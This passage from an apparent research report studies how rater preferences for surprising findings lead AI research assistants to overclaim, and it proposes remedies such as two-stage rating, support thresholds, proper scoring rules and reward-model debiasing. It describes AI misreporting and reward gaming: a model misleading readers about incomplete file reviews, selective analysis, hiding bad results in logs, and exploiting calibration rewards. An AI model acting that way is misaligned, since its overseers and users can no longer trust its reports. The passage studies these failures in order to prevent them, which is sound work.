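Of the possible explanations, a preference among raters for surprising findings has the least direct support. It could explain boasts about a "first ever" paper, but imitation or a tendency to please would explain them equally well. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour also counts against a general preference for bold claims. It added unsupported caveats to other people's findings and reported its own negative result honestly, but it misled the reader in 56 of its 59 incomplete file reviews. Separate pressures to satisfy critics and to make work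 look finished could produce this combination, though the tasks differ too much to be sure.

A developer could separate raters' tastes from the other causes by having copies of a model saved before and after preference training write up the same experimental records. Some records would contain an expected result and others an equally well-supported surprise. If only the later copy exaggerated, imitation of published papers would be an unlikely cause. If that copy exaggerated surprising results more than expected ones, a general habit of claiming success would not explain the difference, and the developer could then examine the raters' choices.

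## Rating procedures that keep interest apart from support

Telling raters to ignore how exciting a finding is would probably not be enough. Mahoney's reviewers all read the same methods, but those who saw unwelcome results gave the methods much lower scores. Some journals avoid this problem by asking reviewers to judge a study before it has any results, and developers could similarly have raters judge the methods before seeing the findings.

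### Registered reports

Journals call such a study a registered report. It goes through three steps:

1. Researchers submit their question, their reasons for asking it and the methods they plan to use. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the methods can answer it, and they can suggest changes before the work begins.
2. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds, as long as the researchers carry out the plan properly.
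3. The researchers run the study and add the results. The reviewers then check only whether the researchers did what they proposed and interpreted the results responsibly.

Journals introduced Registered Reports in 2013, and 295 had adopted the format by 2021, according to the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021).

Null results are far more common in registered reports than in standard papers. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 standard psychology papers. The results were positive in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the standard papers.

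Researchers choose the format themselves, which could explain part of this gap. Someone who doubts a famous finding has more reason than most to want guaranteed publication, so registered reports may test less likely hypotheses. O'Mahony (2023) also points out in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* that Scheel's team found the standard papers by searching for variants of "test the hypothesis" and did not match them to the registered reports by journal or topic. O'Mahony matched each of 170 registered reports to two standard papers from the same journal and period, on topics as similar as possible, and again found a lower share of supported hypotheses among the registered reports.

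Self-selection may explain why the 44% is low, but it does not explain the 96%. If researchers published every study and never adjusted an analysis to suit the data, 96% of results could be positive only if average power were at least 96% and nearly every hypothesis were true. The 44% is much more plausible, because studies with 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate would produce it if slightly under half of the hypotheses were true.

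Registered reports also get better ratings. For *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports* (2021), Soderberg, Errington and colleagues had 353 researchers review 29 registered reports and 57 comparable papers. The registered reports had higher average scores on all 19 criteria, with a mean difference of 0.46 points on a scale from −4 to +4. The difference was clear for the rigour of their methods and analysis, but only slight for the novelty of their questions.

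Careful researchers may prefer registered reports. Half of the comparison papers came from the same lead authors as the registered reports, which reduces this problem, but an author may still save the format for their most careful projects. Nosek (2022), in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, proposed a randomised trial to settle the question. A later review of research on the format in psychology, *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), still calls the evidence limited.

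One randomised experiment suggests that hiding results may do less than its supporters hope. In *Can Results-Blind Selection Improve Science Communication?* (2026), 413 journalists, editors, journalism teachers and students read summaries of real psychology studies, either with or without the results. Participants were more interested in the replicable studies whether or not they saw the results, although the researchers had expected the results to draw them towards studies that later failed to replicate. Hiding the results showed some potential to reduce the preference for findings that matched participants' own beliefs. The studies differed in many ways, so it is unclear what made the replicable ones more appealing, but the experiment is evidence against a strong preference for surprising but unreliable findings.

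### Rating in two stages

A developer could adapt the procedure by changing the order in which raters see a report. Soderberg's reviewers read and scored the introduction and methods, then the results and discussion, and saw the title and abstract last. A rating program could enforce this order and lock each score before showing the next part. Raters would then judge the methods without knowing the outcome, and would see the title and abstract, which have the boldest wording, only after scoring the evidence.

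An assistant that can see results hidden from the raters could try twelve analyses, keep one, and write a sensible methods section for it. The assistant should therefore file its plan before the software lets it open the outcome data. Someone then has to check that it followed the plan, since human researchers often don't follow theirs. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, only 15 of 92 published studies with preregistered plans had followed them fully. Checking an AI assistant should be easier, because a program can record every command and compare it with the plan.

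This use of two-stage rating is a proposal, and the evidence for it comes from journals, not from preference training. It would take more reading time, and someone would have to remove every hint of the outcome from the methods. A model could also earn high ratings with an elaborate plan vague enough to permit almost any analysis, or with a question whose answer everyone knows. Exploratory work needs separate treatment because an assistant that searches for unexpected patterns cannot name them in advance. The assistant could label such patterns as exploratory and test them on data the developer had held back.

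### A rubric with a support threshold

Raters also need to score interest and support separately, because a single overall choice lets excitement make up for weak evidence. In their survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues describe a benchmark in which AI agents tried to improve machine-learning methods. Ratings of a method's innovativeness had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how well it worked. They also warn that a rater who agrees with experts on one quality may not agree with them on another. For example, StatefulDiscovery's AI judge agreed with people less on support than on discovery value.

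The following rubric is a proposal. Raters give each report four scores from 0 to 10:

- Importance is how much the answer would matter, whichever way it came out. Raters score it before seeing the results.
- Support is how far the evidence justifies the claims as worded. For a null result, this includes whether the study could have detected an effect large enough to matter.
- Disclosure is how fully the report describes analyses that failed or disagreed.
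- Interest is how much attention the finding deserves. Raters score it last, and it counts only if support is at least 6.

Suppose three assistants study whether television news affects how closely people's policy positions match their ideology. The striking report concludes that television news pulls voters away from their ideology. It relies on one of twelve analyses and mentions only that some of the others gave weaker results. The modest report finds a slightly closer match among heavy viewers in nine of twelve analyses and describes all twelve.

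The null report estimates an effect very close to zero, with a narrow margin of error. It also includes a positive control, a test that should succeed if the method works. The same method correctly detects that people who follow politics closely hold more consistent views. The *Registered Reports Guidelines* ask reviewers to consider such controls, which help distinguish a real null result from a failed study.

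| Report | Importance | Support | Disclosure | Interest | Simple sum | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking | 6 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Modest | 6 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 23 | 23 |
| Well-run null | 6 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 24 | 24 |

The scores are invented, but they show how the ranking can change. With a simple sum, the striking report ranks first because its interest score makes up for its weak support and poor disclosure. With the threshold, it ranks last and the null report ranks first.

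The result depends on raters scoring support accurately. If they could not see the discarded analyses, they might give the striking report 7 for support and 7 for disclosure. The report would then pass the threshold and win easily with 30 points.

A sharp threshold also magnifies small errors. A report that moves from 5 to 6 on support gains one point for support and up to ten for interest. Suppose a rater's support scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of one point. A report that deserves a 5 will reach 6 about 16% of the time. If the assistant writes sixteen such drafts and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 94%. Averaging the scores of four independent raters reduces these chances to about 2% and 31%.

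A developer could avoid the jump by multiplying interest by support and dividing by ten. The three reports would then total 20, 22.1 and 23.6, the same ranking as under the threshold. The method resembles the earlier expected-value calculation, which weights a claim's worth by its chance of being true.

Asking raters for separate scores does not guarantee that they judge each quality separately, as the 0.94 correlation between Mahoney's methods scores and recommendations shows. One group of raters could score support from a neutrally worded version of the report while another group scores interest. Developers would also need to keep the scores separate in training, perhaps with a reward model for each. If they recorded only which report was preferred overall, a single reward model could again learn to favor exciting reports over better-supported ones. Even with separate scores, the assistant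 being trained could earn disclosure points by running and listing trivial analyses that were bound to fail.

### The paired-report test

Before paying for a new rating procedure, a developer could measure whether its raters favour surprise at all. The test uses pairs of reports with the same question, methods, sample size and standard error, but opposite outcomes. In the television example, one report would find that heavy viewers' positions fit their ideology more closely, and the other would find that they fit less closely by exactly the same amount. Both results are positive, so a dislike of null results cannot affect the choice. The developer would run the test as follows:

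1. Ask a separate group of similar raters which outcome they expect, to establish which report is surprising.
2. Write both reports in the same words, changing only what the outcome requires.
3. Show the reports in random order and ask which is better overall, which is better supported and which is more interesting.
4. Count how often raters choose the surprising report, and compare the share with 50%.

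Raters who see two nearly identical reports may guess the purpose of the comparison. To hide it, the developer can pair reports on different topics, one with a surprising outcome and one with an expected outcome. Half of the raters see the outcomes swapped, so a preference for one topic cancels out. It is practical to ask people to judge many altered reports. In *Publication Bias in Academic Decision-Making in Clinical Psychology*, 303 researchers each judged 16 fictitious abstracts that varied in statistical significance and in whether the results fitted the hypothesis.

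The number of judgments needed depends on the size of the preference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 60% preference at the 5% significance level, using a two-sided test, the developer needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The same formula gives the numbers for other preferences.

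| Raters who choose the surprising report | Independent judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

A test with 194 judgments takes little work, since that is about 0.3% of the number of comparisons Stiennon's team collected for summaries. But it could easily miss a 52% preference for the surprising report, and a preference of that size nearly doubled the share of striking drafts in the earlier example with a weak penalty. If exactly half of the 194 judgments favoured the surprising report, the 95% confidence interval would still run from 43% to 57%.

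The judgments also have to be independent. If each rater judges ten pairs and answers from the same rater correlate at 0.1, the developer needs 1.9 times as many judgments, or about 369 instead of 194. Asking one AI rater about the same pair 194 times would measure only how it rates that pair, so the developer should write many different pairs.

Asking about interest and support separately makes the result easier to interpret. Raters may have good reason to find a surprising report more interesting, since it would teach them more if true, but not to call it better supported when the evidence is the same. If they clearly favored the surprising report on support, that would be a mistake, and it would distort the rubric's support score. The test is a proposal for use with preference raters, and passing it would not show that they can spot a spurious result.

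### Questions with known answers

Companies that hire raters often mix in golden questions, whose answers they already know. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), Liu, Cai and colleagues studied how to use these questions in preference data, with a bonus for raters who do well. They concluded that a good golden question has a highly certain answer and looks like an ordinary question. In experiments with paid raters, golden questions were better at revealing how people were working than the usual attention checks, which are instructions to give a particular answer.

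Suppose a careful rater answers 95% of golden questions correctly and a careless one guesses, getting 50%. A rater who is careful half the time will get about 72.5% right, so enough questions will reveal the lapses. But a careful rater who prefers surprising findings could pass every question if the right answer is never the duller report.

Developers would therefore need golden questions based on data that they know contains no effect. One way to make such data is to shuffle the outcome column in a real dataset, which leaves only chance relationships with the other columns. One assistant can then search the data for a striking pattern and write it up, while another runs a single planned test and reports that it found nothing. Raters should prefer the second report, at least when they can see how many analyses each assistant ran.

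Real data can also provide true nulls. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), Thomas, Gligorić and Shah used peer reviews from 2020. Public chatbots did not yet exist, so they assumed that people had written the reviews. Any analysis that finds many AI-written reviews among them is wrong. They also used food diaries from consecutive days with no diet programme in between, so people should have eaten less on the second day only about half the time.

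If every dataset were null, raters would learn to choose the duller report every time. The developer should also include datasets with a real but surprising effect, and track separately how often raters accept false surprises and how often they reject true ones. Even a planned test will give a significant result by chance in about 5% of null datasets. The developer should remove those datasets, because a rater who believes an honest report of such a result has done nothing wrong.

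True-null questions for research raters are still a proposal. Liu and Cai's team tested golden questions on ordinary preference data. Developers would also have to pay raters for each answer, which would add nothing new to the training data. If developers use the same datasets to test the assistant, it could learn to recognise them, for example because shuffling has removed the usual relationship between income and education. The assistant could then report honestly on these datasets and still overclaim elsewhere.

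### Letting raters see the discarded work

Several of these safeguards require raters to know what the assistant left out. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two AI agents data from the same American health survey. They told one to find a link between higher vitamin D and less depression, and the other to find no link. Both had to use defensible methods, and both succeeded.

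The table puts their results on the same scale, as the change in a depression score for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood. The score runs from 0 to 27.

| Agent's instruction | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Find no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

The agents' conclusions conflict even though their numbers are largely compatible. The second agent's interval includes the first agent's estimate, and both results suggest that any link is tiny. A rater with both analyses could see this immediately, but a rater with only the first might reward a report that vitamin D protects against depression.

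Human researchers often leave out analyses with negative results. *A manifesto for reproducible science* (Munafò, Nosek and colleagues, 2017) cites a comparison of published psychology reports with their original plans. About 70% of the reports failed to mention at least one outcome measure, and the missing measures were much more likely to have shown negative results.

Fa and Culjak propose that researchers submit a package that lets others rerun the analysis, and that reviewers use an agent to try to break the main claim. Developers could give raters similar help, with a program that counts the analyses in the assistant's log and lists their results, and a second agent that looks for reasonable alternative analyses that change the conclusion. This is also a proposal, and Fa and Culjak's example shows why the information matters but not that raters would use it well.

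Logs can run to thousands of lines, so raters would depend on the summary. A second agent would require more computing for every report. An assistant could hide a bad result among hundreds of trivial ones. As in Gelman and Loken's forking paths, it could also look at a graph, guess which analysis will succeed and run only that one, so that the log shows a single clean test.

### Scoring overstatement automatically

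An automatic score could help raters judge whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that takes a claim from a paper's abstract or introduction, finds the relevant evidence in the rest of the paper, and scores the claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). The dataset holds 10,641 claims from 872 machine-learning papers, and the system was trained on 6,449 of them, from 536 papers. Eight AI models chose the evidence and scored the claims, both with and without the paper's peer reviews.

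To check these scores, two evaluators with PhD-level training each rated 30 claims. The agreement between the AI and human ratings was 0.62, where 1 would be perfect. This is encouraging for such a subjective judgment, but the sample was very small. Training raised the correlation between the average AI scores and those of the best small model tested from 0.43 to 0.65.

In a case study, James's team kept the evidence from one paper fixed and changed only the claim. One version said "We formally prove" that a training method makes a model's internal representations of text converge. It scored 0.85 because the paper contained experiments but no proof. Another version, which began "Our observations suggest" and described the movement as one of several factors, scored 0.1.

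That is the right behaviour for a measure of wording, but a model trained to lower the score could weaken every claim without doing any better research. The score also relies on evidence in the paper, so a cautiously worded chance result could still get a low score if the assistant left out the analyses that contradicted it. James and colleagues say that a high score should lead to closer human review, not automatic rejection. They tested the system as a detector and did not train a research assistant against it. If a developer did use it as a reward, the rubric's interest score could discourage empty caution, since a claim with almost no content deserves little attention.

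### Committing to an analysis before the model exists

Preregistration usually works because the data do not exist when researchers commit to a plan. That protection disappears when they use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to classify thousands of documents. The researchers or an AI research assistant can run the model immediately and keep changing the prompt until they get the answer they want.

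Thomas, Gligorić and Shah suggest fixing the prompt, settings and statistical test in advance, and using the first suitable model released afterwards. They tried 11 set-ups on 20 models with their peer reviews and food diaries. A set-up counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or judged the second day lower in calories at least 53% of the time. The next model would have blocked 17 of 23 hacks on the reviews and 32 of 44 on the diaries, or about 73% overall. They also preregistered an experiment, in which the next model blocked six of seven hacks.

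Luck explains much of the diary result. About 24% of all usable combinations of model and set-up reached the 53% threshold, and a set-up that had succeeded on one model succeeded on the next only slightly more often, 27% of the time. For the reviews, the figures were about 12% and 26%, so some of those hacks carried over between models. The procedure therefore works much like testing a finding on new data. It removes results that came from picking a lucky set-up, but not those from a prompt that biases every model in the same direction.

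The procedure did not make real effects noticeably harder to find. When Thomas and colleagues added effects of known size to the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a repeat test with the same model did. The main drawback is the wait for the next suitable model, which would have been a median of 10.3 days for someone who preregistered on a random day during the study.

Ten days may be acceptable for a published study, but it is far too long for a training process that must score thousands of reports. A developer could instead repeat the analysis with one existing model that the assistant cannot access, though nobody in this study tested that version. The assistant could still get around either procedure by registering many set-ups and reporting only the one that worked, so the developer would need to count every registration as well as every result.

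## Calibration methods that reward surprise only when the claim is right

Two-stage rating and separate support scores still depend on how well raters judge evidence. When someone can later test a claim, developers can instead reward the assistant based on the result. The assistant states the probability that its claim is true, and a formula computes a score from that probability and the outcome.

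### Scoring a claim against the reader's prior

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A rule that adds up the stated confidence of every claim that proves true is not proper, because forecasters always do best by claiming certainty. The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false, and lower is better. Another proper rule, the log score, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

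A developer who also wants to reward surprise can measure the log score against the reader's prior. If the reader gave the claim probability *p*₀ before the report and the assistant reports *p*, the score is

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} \ln\dfrac{p}{p_0} & \text{if the claim is true} \\[2ex] \ln\dfrac{1-p}{1-p_0} & \text{if the claim is false} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the reader gave a claim a 5% chance and the evidence justifies 45.7%, the figure calculated earlier for a significant result from a single test. The table shows the assistant's reward for different reports.

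| Reported probability | Score if true | Score if false | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.39 | −0.17 | 0.54 |
| 45.7% | 2.21 | −0.56 | 0.71 |
| 70% | 2.64 | −1.15 | 0.58 |
| 95% | 2.94 | −2.94 | −0.25 |

An assistant that exaggerates its confidence to 95% gains a little when the claim is true but loses much more when it is false. It would score better by repeating what the reader already believed.

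The same holds for any claim. If the true probability is *q*, the average score for reporting *p* is

$$q \ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0} = D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0) - D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The last term is the penalty for misreporting. It is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so honest reporting gives the highest expected score. For the 95% report, the penalty is 0.96, which lowers the expected score from 0.71 to −0.25. An honest assistant's expected score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior, which is the Bayesian surprise of a reader who updates correctly. The assistant therefore scores higher for surprising claims, but only as far as the evidence justifies the surprise.

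The score also discourages selective reporting, even if raters never see the discarded analyses. An assistant that gave the best result from twenty independent tests a 45.7% chance of being right, when the true chance is about 8%, would lose 0.35 points on average. Unexpected null results can earn as much as positive ones. For example, if a reader was 80% sure of an effect and a strong study lowers the chance to 20%, an honest report earns 0.83 points.

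### Training models to state honest confidence

The closest experiments use simpler scores, mostly on questions with known answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions and state its confidence *c*. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct and the model reports that probability honestly, the expected reward is

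$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer with honest confidence.

In one test, the model had to combine facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. It answered 62.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for a model rewarded only for correct answers. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence, was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the other model. On maths problems, the calibration errors were 0.10 and 0.26, again with almost no difference in accuracy. On six datasets unlike the training questions, they were 0.21 and 0.46, a proportionally smaller improvement.

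The reward for correct answers is essential. With the Brier score alone, an answer correctly judged 60% likely to be right has an expected loss of 0.24, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, has a loss of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models learn to exploit this, with some replying "Unknown" at a confidence of 0. The table gives the accuracy of the smallest model they tested, Qwen2.5-3B, on questions with some of the source paragraphs removed.

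| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness minus the Brier score | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the chance of success is below 50%, doubling the Brier term rewards an answer that is sure to be wrong more than an honest attempt, which explains why accuracy fell most on harder questions. The doubled term did no harm on one set of maths problems but reduced accuracy to zero on another, so a developer cannot conclude from one good test result that a flawed rule is safe.

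Researchers disagree about whether even the sound version reduces accuracy. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found that it did on difficult maths problems. They argue that when a model is overconfident, the changes that improve its accuracy tend to conflict with those that improve its calibration. This does not contradict the result of Damani's team, which describes the best possible model, not how training reaches it. Ma's team separately rewarded the words of the solution and the stated confidence. Across five maths benchmarks, their model was as accurate as one rewarded only for correctness, and it beat the combined reward by 4.3%. Training reduced its calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128.

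Xu, Liang and colleagues (*DualStake*, 2026) trained agents that search Wikipedia before answering, a task closer to research. The agent in effect bets its stated confidence on its answer, winning that amount if it is right and losing it if it is wrong. Calibration error averaged 0.178 across eight sets of questions, compared with 0.518 for agents rewarded only for good answers, and accuracy did not fall. But the bet is not a proper scoring rule, because an agent with a 60% chance of being right should stake the maximum, just like one with a 95% chance. Longer training might therefore push the agent's confidence to extremes, which is partly why the team limited the effective stake to between 0.1 and 0.9.

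Xu and colleagues also found that confidence was better calibrated when stated between the last search and the answer than when stated after the answer. A research assistant could likewise record its confidence before it writes the abstract.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares five proper scoring rules for training a model to forecast news events. The model trained on 7,076 questions whose answers were already known, but it saw only information from before each event. On new questions, training with the Brier score lowered the model's average Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165, and training with the log score reduced calibration error from 0.110 to 0.043. A rule that concentrated on forecasts near 50% reduced calibration error only to 0.095. All five rules reward honesty in theory, but they gave noticeably different results after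 the same number of training steps.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) came closest to working with research claims in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* They built 96,000 hypotheses from biological data, for example that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. A model read up to 16 related results and stated the probability that the hypothesis was true, which was then checked against an experiment the model had not seen. Half of the hypotheses were true, so answering 50% every time would give a Brier score of 0.25.

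Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not significantly beat this score. They rated a true hypothesis above a false one about three times in four, but their probabilities were too low overall. Training a smaller open model with proper scoring rules brought the Brier score below 0.25 in all three areas of biology, and to 0.177 on average for the best version. When the team trained the model on two areas and tested it on the third, its probabilities stayed well calibrated. But it was much worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones, which suggests that calibration training cannot replace knowledge of the field.

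Igoe's team also found that models tended to change their probabilities more than the evidence justified. This error makes a weak but striking result look informative. The models' low probabilities may partly reflect the test's design, because the team had balanced true and false hypotheses. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly.

None of this shows that a model can judge a whole research project. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that earlier calibration training dealt with single answers, not with whether an agent would eventually succeed at a long task.

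### Calibrating raters on settled claims

Developers could calibrate raters in a similar way by giving them practice on claims that later research has settled. This is a proposal for raters of research reports, and it would work as follows:

1. The developer collects reports of findings that other researchers have since tried to replicate, and hides the outcomes.
2. Before reading each report, the rater states how likely the claim seems. After reading it, the rater states how likely a replication is to succeed.
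3. The program reveals the outcome and the rater's Brier score.
4. After many claims, the developer compares the rater's estimates with the outcomes, separately for surprising and unsurprising claims.

The program should use the Brier score as well as calibration. As *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) explains, if 30% of studies replicate, a forecast of 30% for every study is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish the studies that will replicate from those that won't.

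Surprising and unsurprising claims should be compared separately because an overall correction can hide a bias towards surprise. Suppose a rater gives each claim in a group a 70% chance of replicating, and half the claims are surprising. If 40% of the surprising claims and 70% of the others replicate, the overall rate is 55%. Lowering every estimate to 55% would correct the average, but the rater would still overrate surprising claims and would now underrate the others. The developer should instead lower the estimates for surprising claims to 40% and leave the others at 70%.

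A developer could detect a gap as large as 30 points with existing replications, but would need nearly 400 claims of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap. The four forecasting projects that Gordon and colleagues combined contained only 103 replications. The outcomes may also have been in an AI rater's training data, so testing it requires recent or unpublished ones.

Held-out data would give raters more practice. A developer can let an assistant analyse half of a dataset, have raters judge its claims, and then test the claims on the other half. This quickly exposes chance findings and selective analysis, but not faults that both halves share, such as a misleading survey question. Raters would therefore also need to practise on some claims tested in new studies.

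Developers can correct an AI rater's probabilities directly. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used an AI judge to estimate the chance that a maths answer was correct, then fitted a two-parameter correction to 1,024 answers whose correctness they knew. If the correction halves the log-odds, for example, a stated 95% becomes 81%. They then trained another model with the corrected probability as the reward, and its accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a model trained with the answer key.

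The judge's calibration error on the trained model's own answers was 0.074, about half that of a comparison judge built on the same language model. But when the researchers trained only on problems that the model usually failed, the judge gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, and only 17% were. Surprising claims are also usually false, so a judge that is well calibrated on ordinary claims may still overestimate the chance that a surprising one is true.

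### Correcting the reward model

A developer can also try to remove an unwanted preference after the reward model has learned it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes one such method for length. It treats the reward as the sum of a fair reward and a part that depends only on length, estimates the second part by regression, and subtracts it. For surprise, the corrected reward would be

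$$r'(y) = r(y) - \gamma \cdot z(y)$$

where *z* is how surprising the report's claim is and *γ* is the estimated bonus for surprise.

The estimate can be wrong if surprising reports differ from others in other ways. Suppose the true bonus is 0.405 points, as in the earlier example, but the surprising reports are also better supported, which raises their ratings by another 0.2 points. A regression on surprise alone would estimate the bonus at 0.605, and subtracting that would penalise those reports for their good evidence. The developer therefore has to control for support in the regression or estimate the bonus from pairs like those in the paired-report test.

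Subtracting even the correct 0.405 could overcorrect. Suppose two claims each have a 45.7% chance of being true given the evidence, but readers had given one a 5% chance beforehand and the other 40%. Scored against these priors, honest reports earn 0.71 for the first claim and less than 0.01 for the second, because readers learned much more from the first. Some preference for the surprising report is therefore legitimate. A better correction would add the justified change in belief to the regression and subtract only the remaining bonus for surprise.

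Attempts to correct for length show that a crude correction can do harm. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), correcting for length alone improved a reward model's accuracy on hard comparisons, but reduced its accuracy on easy ones and on unfamiliar data far more than a more selective method did.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, corrected biases in reward models by editing their internal activations, the numbers a model computes while reading. To find a preference against uncertainty, they gave a reward model the same answers with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They averaged the differences in its activations and removed the component along that average before the model produced its score.

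Before the correction, all five reward models tested preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged. The correction reduced this preference in every model. Similar corrections reduced length bias in all five models, and in three they reduced bias about an answer's position in a list. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed within a point of the original 70.1%.

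Fein's team had less success with two other biases. The reward models gave higher scores to answers that agreed with the user, and the researchers could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. They also found no simple way to remove the models' weak preference for the writing styles of particular language models. The team did not test surprise. A preference for surprising claims may resemble the agreement bias more than the length bias, because it mixes a bias with something worth rewarding.

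The strength of a correction matters too. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between a reward model's preference for "high", "medium" or "low" stated confidence and whether the answer was right. Fully removing the preference for confidence raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model. In another, initially better calibrated model, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while a half-strength correction did no harm. Removing a reward model's entire response to surprise could likewise discard useful information.

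Correcting one bias can create another problem, even when the correction works. Lamparth and colleagues trained a model with a penalty for length, and its average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. But its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. Penalising surprising claims might similarly make an assistant's wording bolder. Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of reports would not reveal this, so the developer has to train an assistant with it and check the new reports for other changes. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth's team surveyed included enough evidence to rule out such a side effect.

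### Unsettled claims, priors and vagueness

Scores based on outcomes work only if someone finds out whether the claim was true. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) notes that direct replications are costly and slow, and many claims never get one. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) considers the usual calibration methods largely infeasible for open-ended reports because such reports have no definitive reference answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes rewards from real events as sparse and delayed, which is a serious problem when training needs thousands of scores.

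A developer could test a random sample of claims. If it tests 5% of claims and counts each score twenty times, the average reward is the same as if it had tested every claim, although individual rewards vary far more. The assistant must not be able to predict which claims will be tested, or it could exaggerate only the others. Replacing the missing tests with a model's predictions would be risky, because *SciPredict* (2026) found severe calibration failures when models predicted the results of new experiments.

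A replication is also an imperfect test. If it has 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the claim in the main example has a 44% chance of replicating, up from 9% under the reader's prior. The assistant should therefore forecast the result of the replication, not the truth of the claim. Its expected score for an honest forecast falls from 0.71 to 0.41 because the outcome is less informative.

Someone must also choose the prior. A wrong prior does not change the best probability to report, because it shifts the score by the same amount whatever probability the assistant gives, but it does change which claims are worth making. If the developer records a prior of 5% for a claim that specialists already consider 50% likely, the assistant can score 0.83 on average by repeating the specialists' estimate. The assistant should therefore never set the priors, which should come from people who know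 the field and have not seen the report.

Each claim needs its own prior. If every answer to a question had a prior of 5%, the assistant could make an absurd claim, give it a probability of zero and earn 0.05, which is more than it could expect from an honest claim with less than about a 13% chance of being true. With separate priors, the readers' prior for the absurd claim would already be close to zero, so rejecting it would earn almost nothing. A fixed bonus for true claims, as in Damani's reward, would also discourage absurd claims, but it would reward truisms. The developer also has to limit reported probabilities to a range such as 1% to 99%, because the assistant would otherwise lose infinitely many points if a claim it reported as certain proved false.

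*Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring an explanation by how much it improves forecasts of an experiment beyond a plain description of the plan. In 72 tests on models that predict chemical toxicity, an AI agent's explanations reduced the differences between repeated forecasts by 64.5% but hardly improved their accuracy. Explanations from another run of the same kind of experiment had nearly the same effect. In a separate check, an explanation written by the researchers did improve accuracy, so the method can detect a useful one. A rater who took agreement between forecasts as a sign of quality would have rewarded explanations that did little to improve accuracy.

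Penalizing only overclaiming, as the automatic overstatement score does, would reward vagueness and could encourage the unnecessary caveats that recent GPT models already add. Scoring a claim against the prior gives the assistant a reason to be specific, since raising a reader's confidence from 97% to 98% adds only about 0.002 to the score. But this works only if the assistant states in advance which result would count against its claim. For claims too vague to test, a developer would still have to rely on raters and a minimum score for support.
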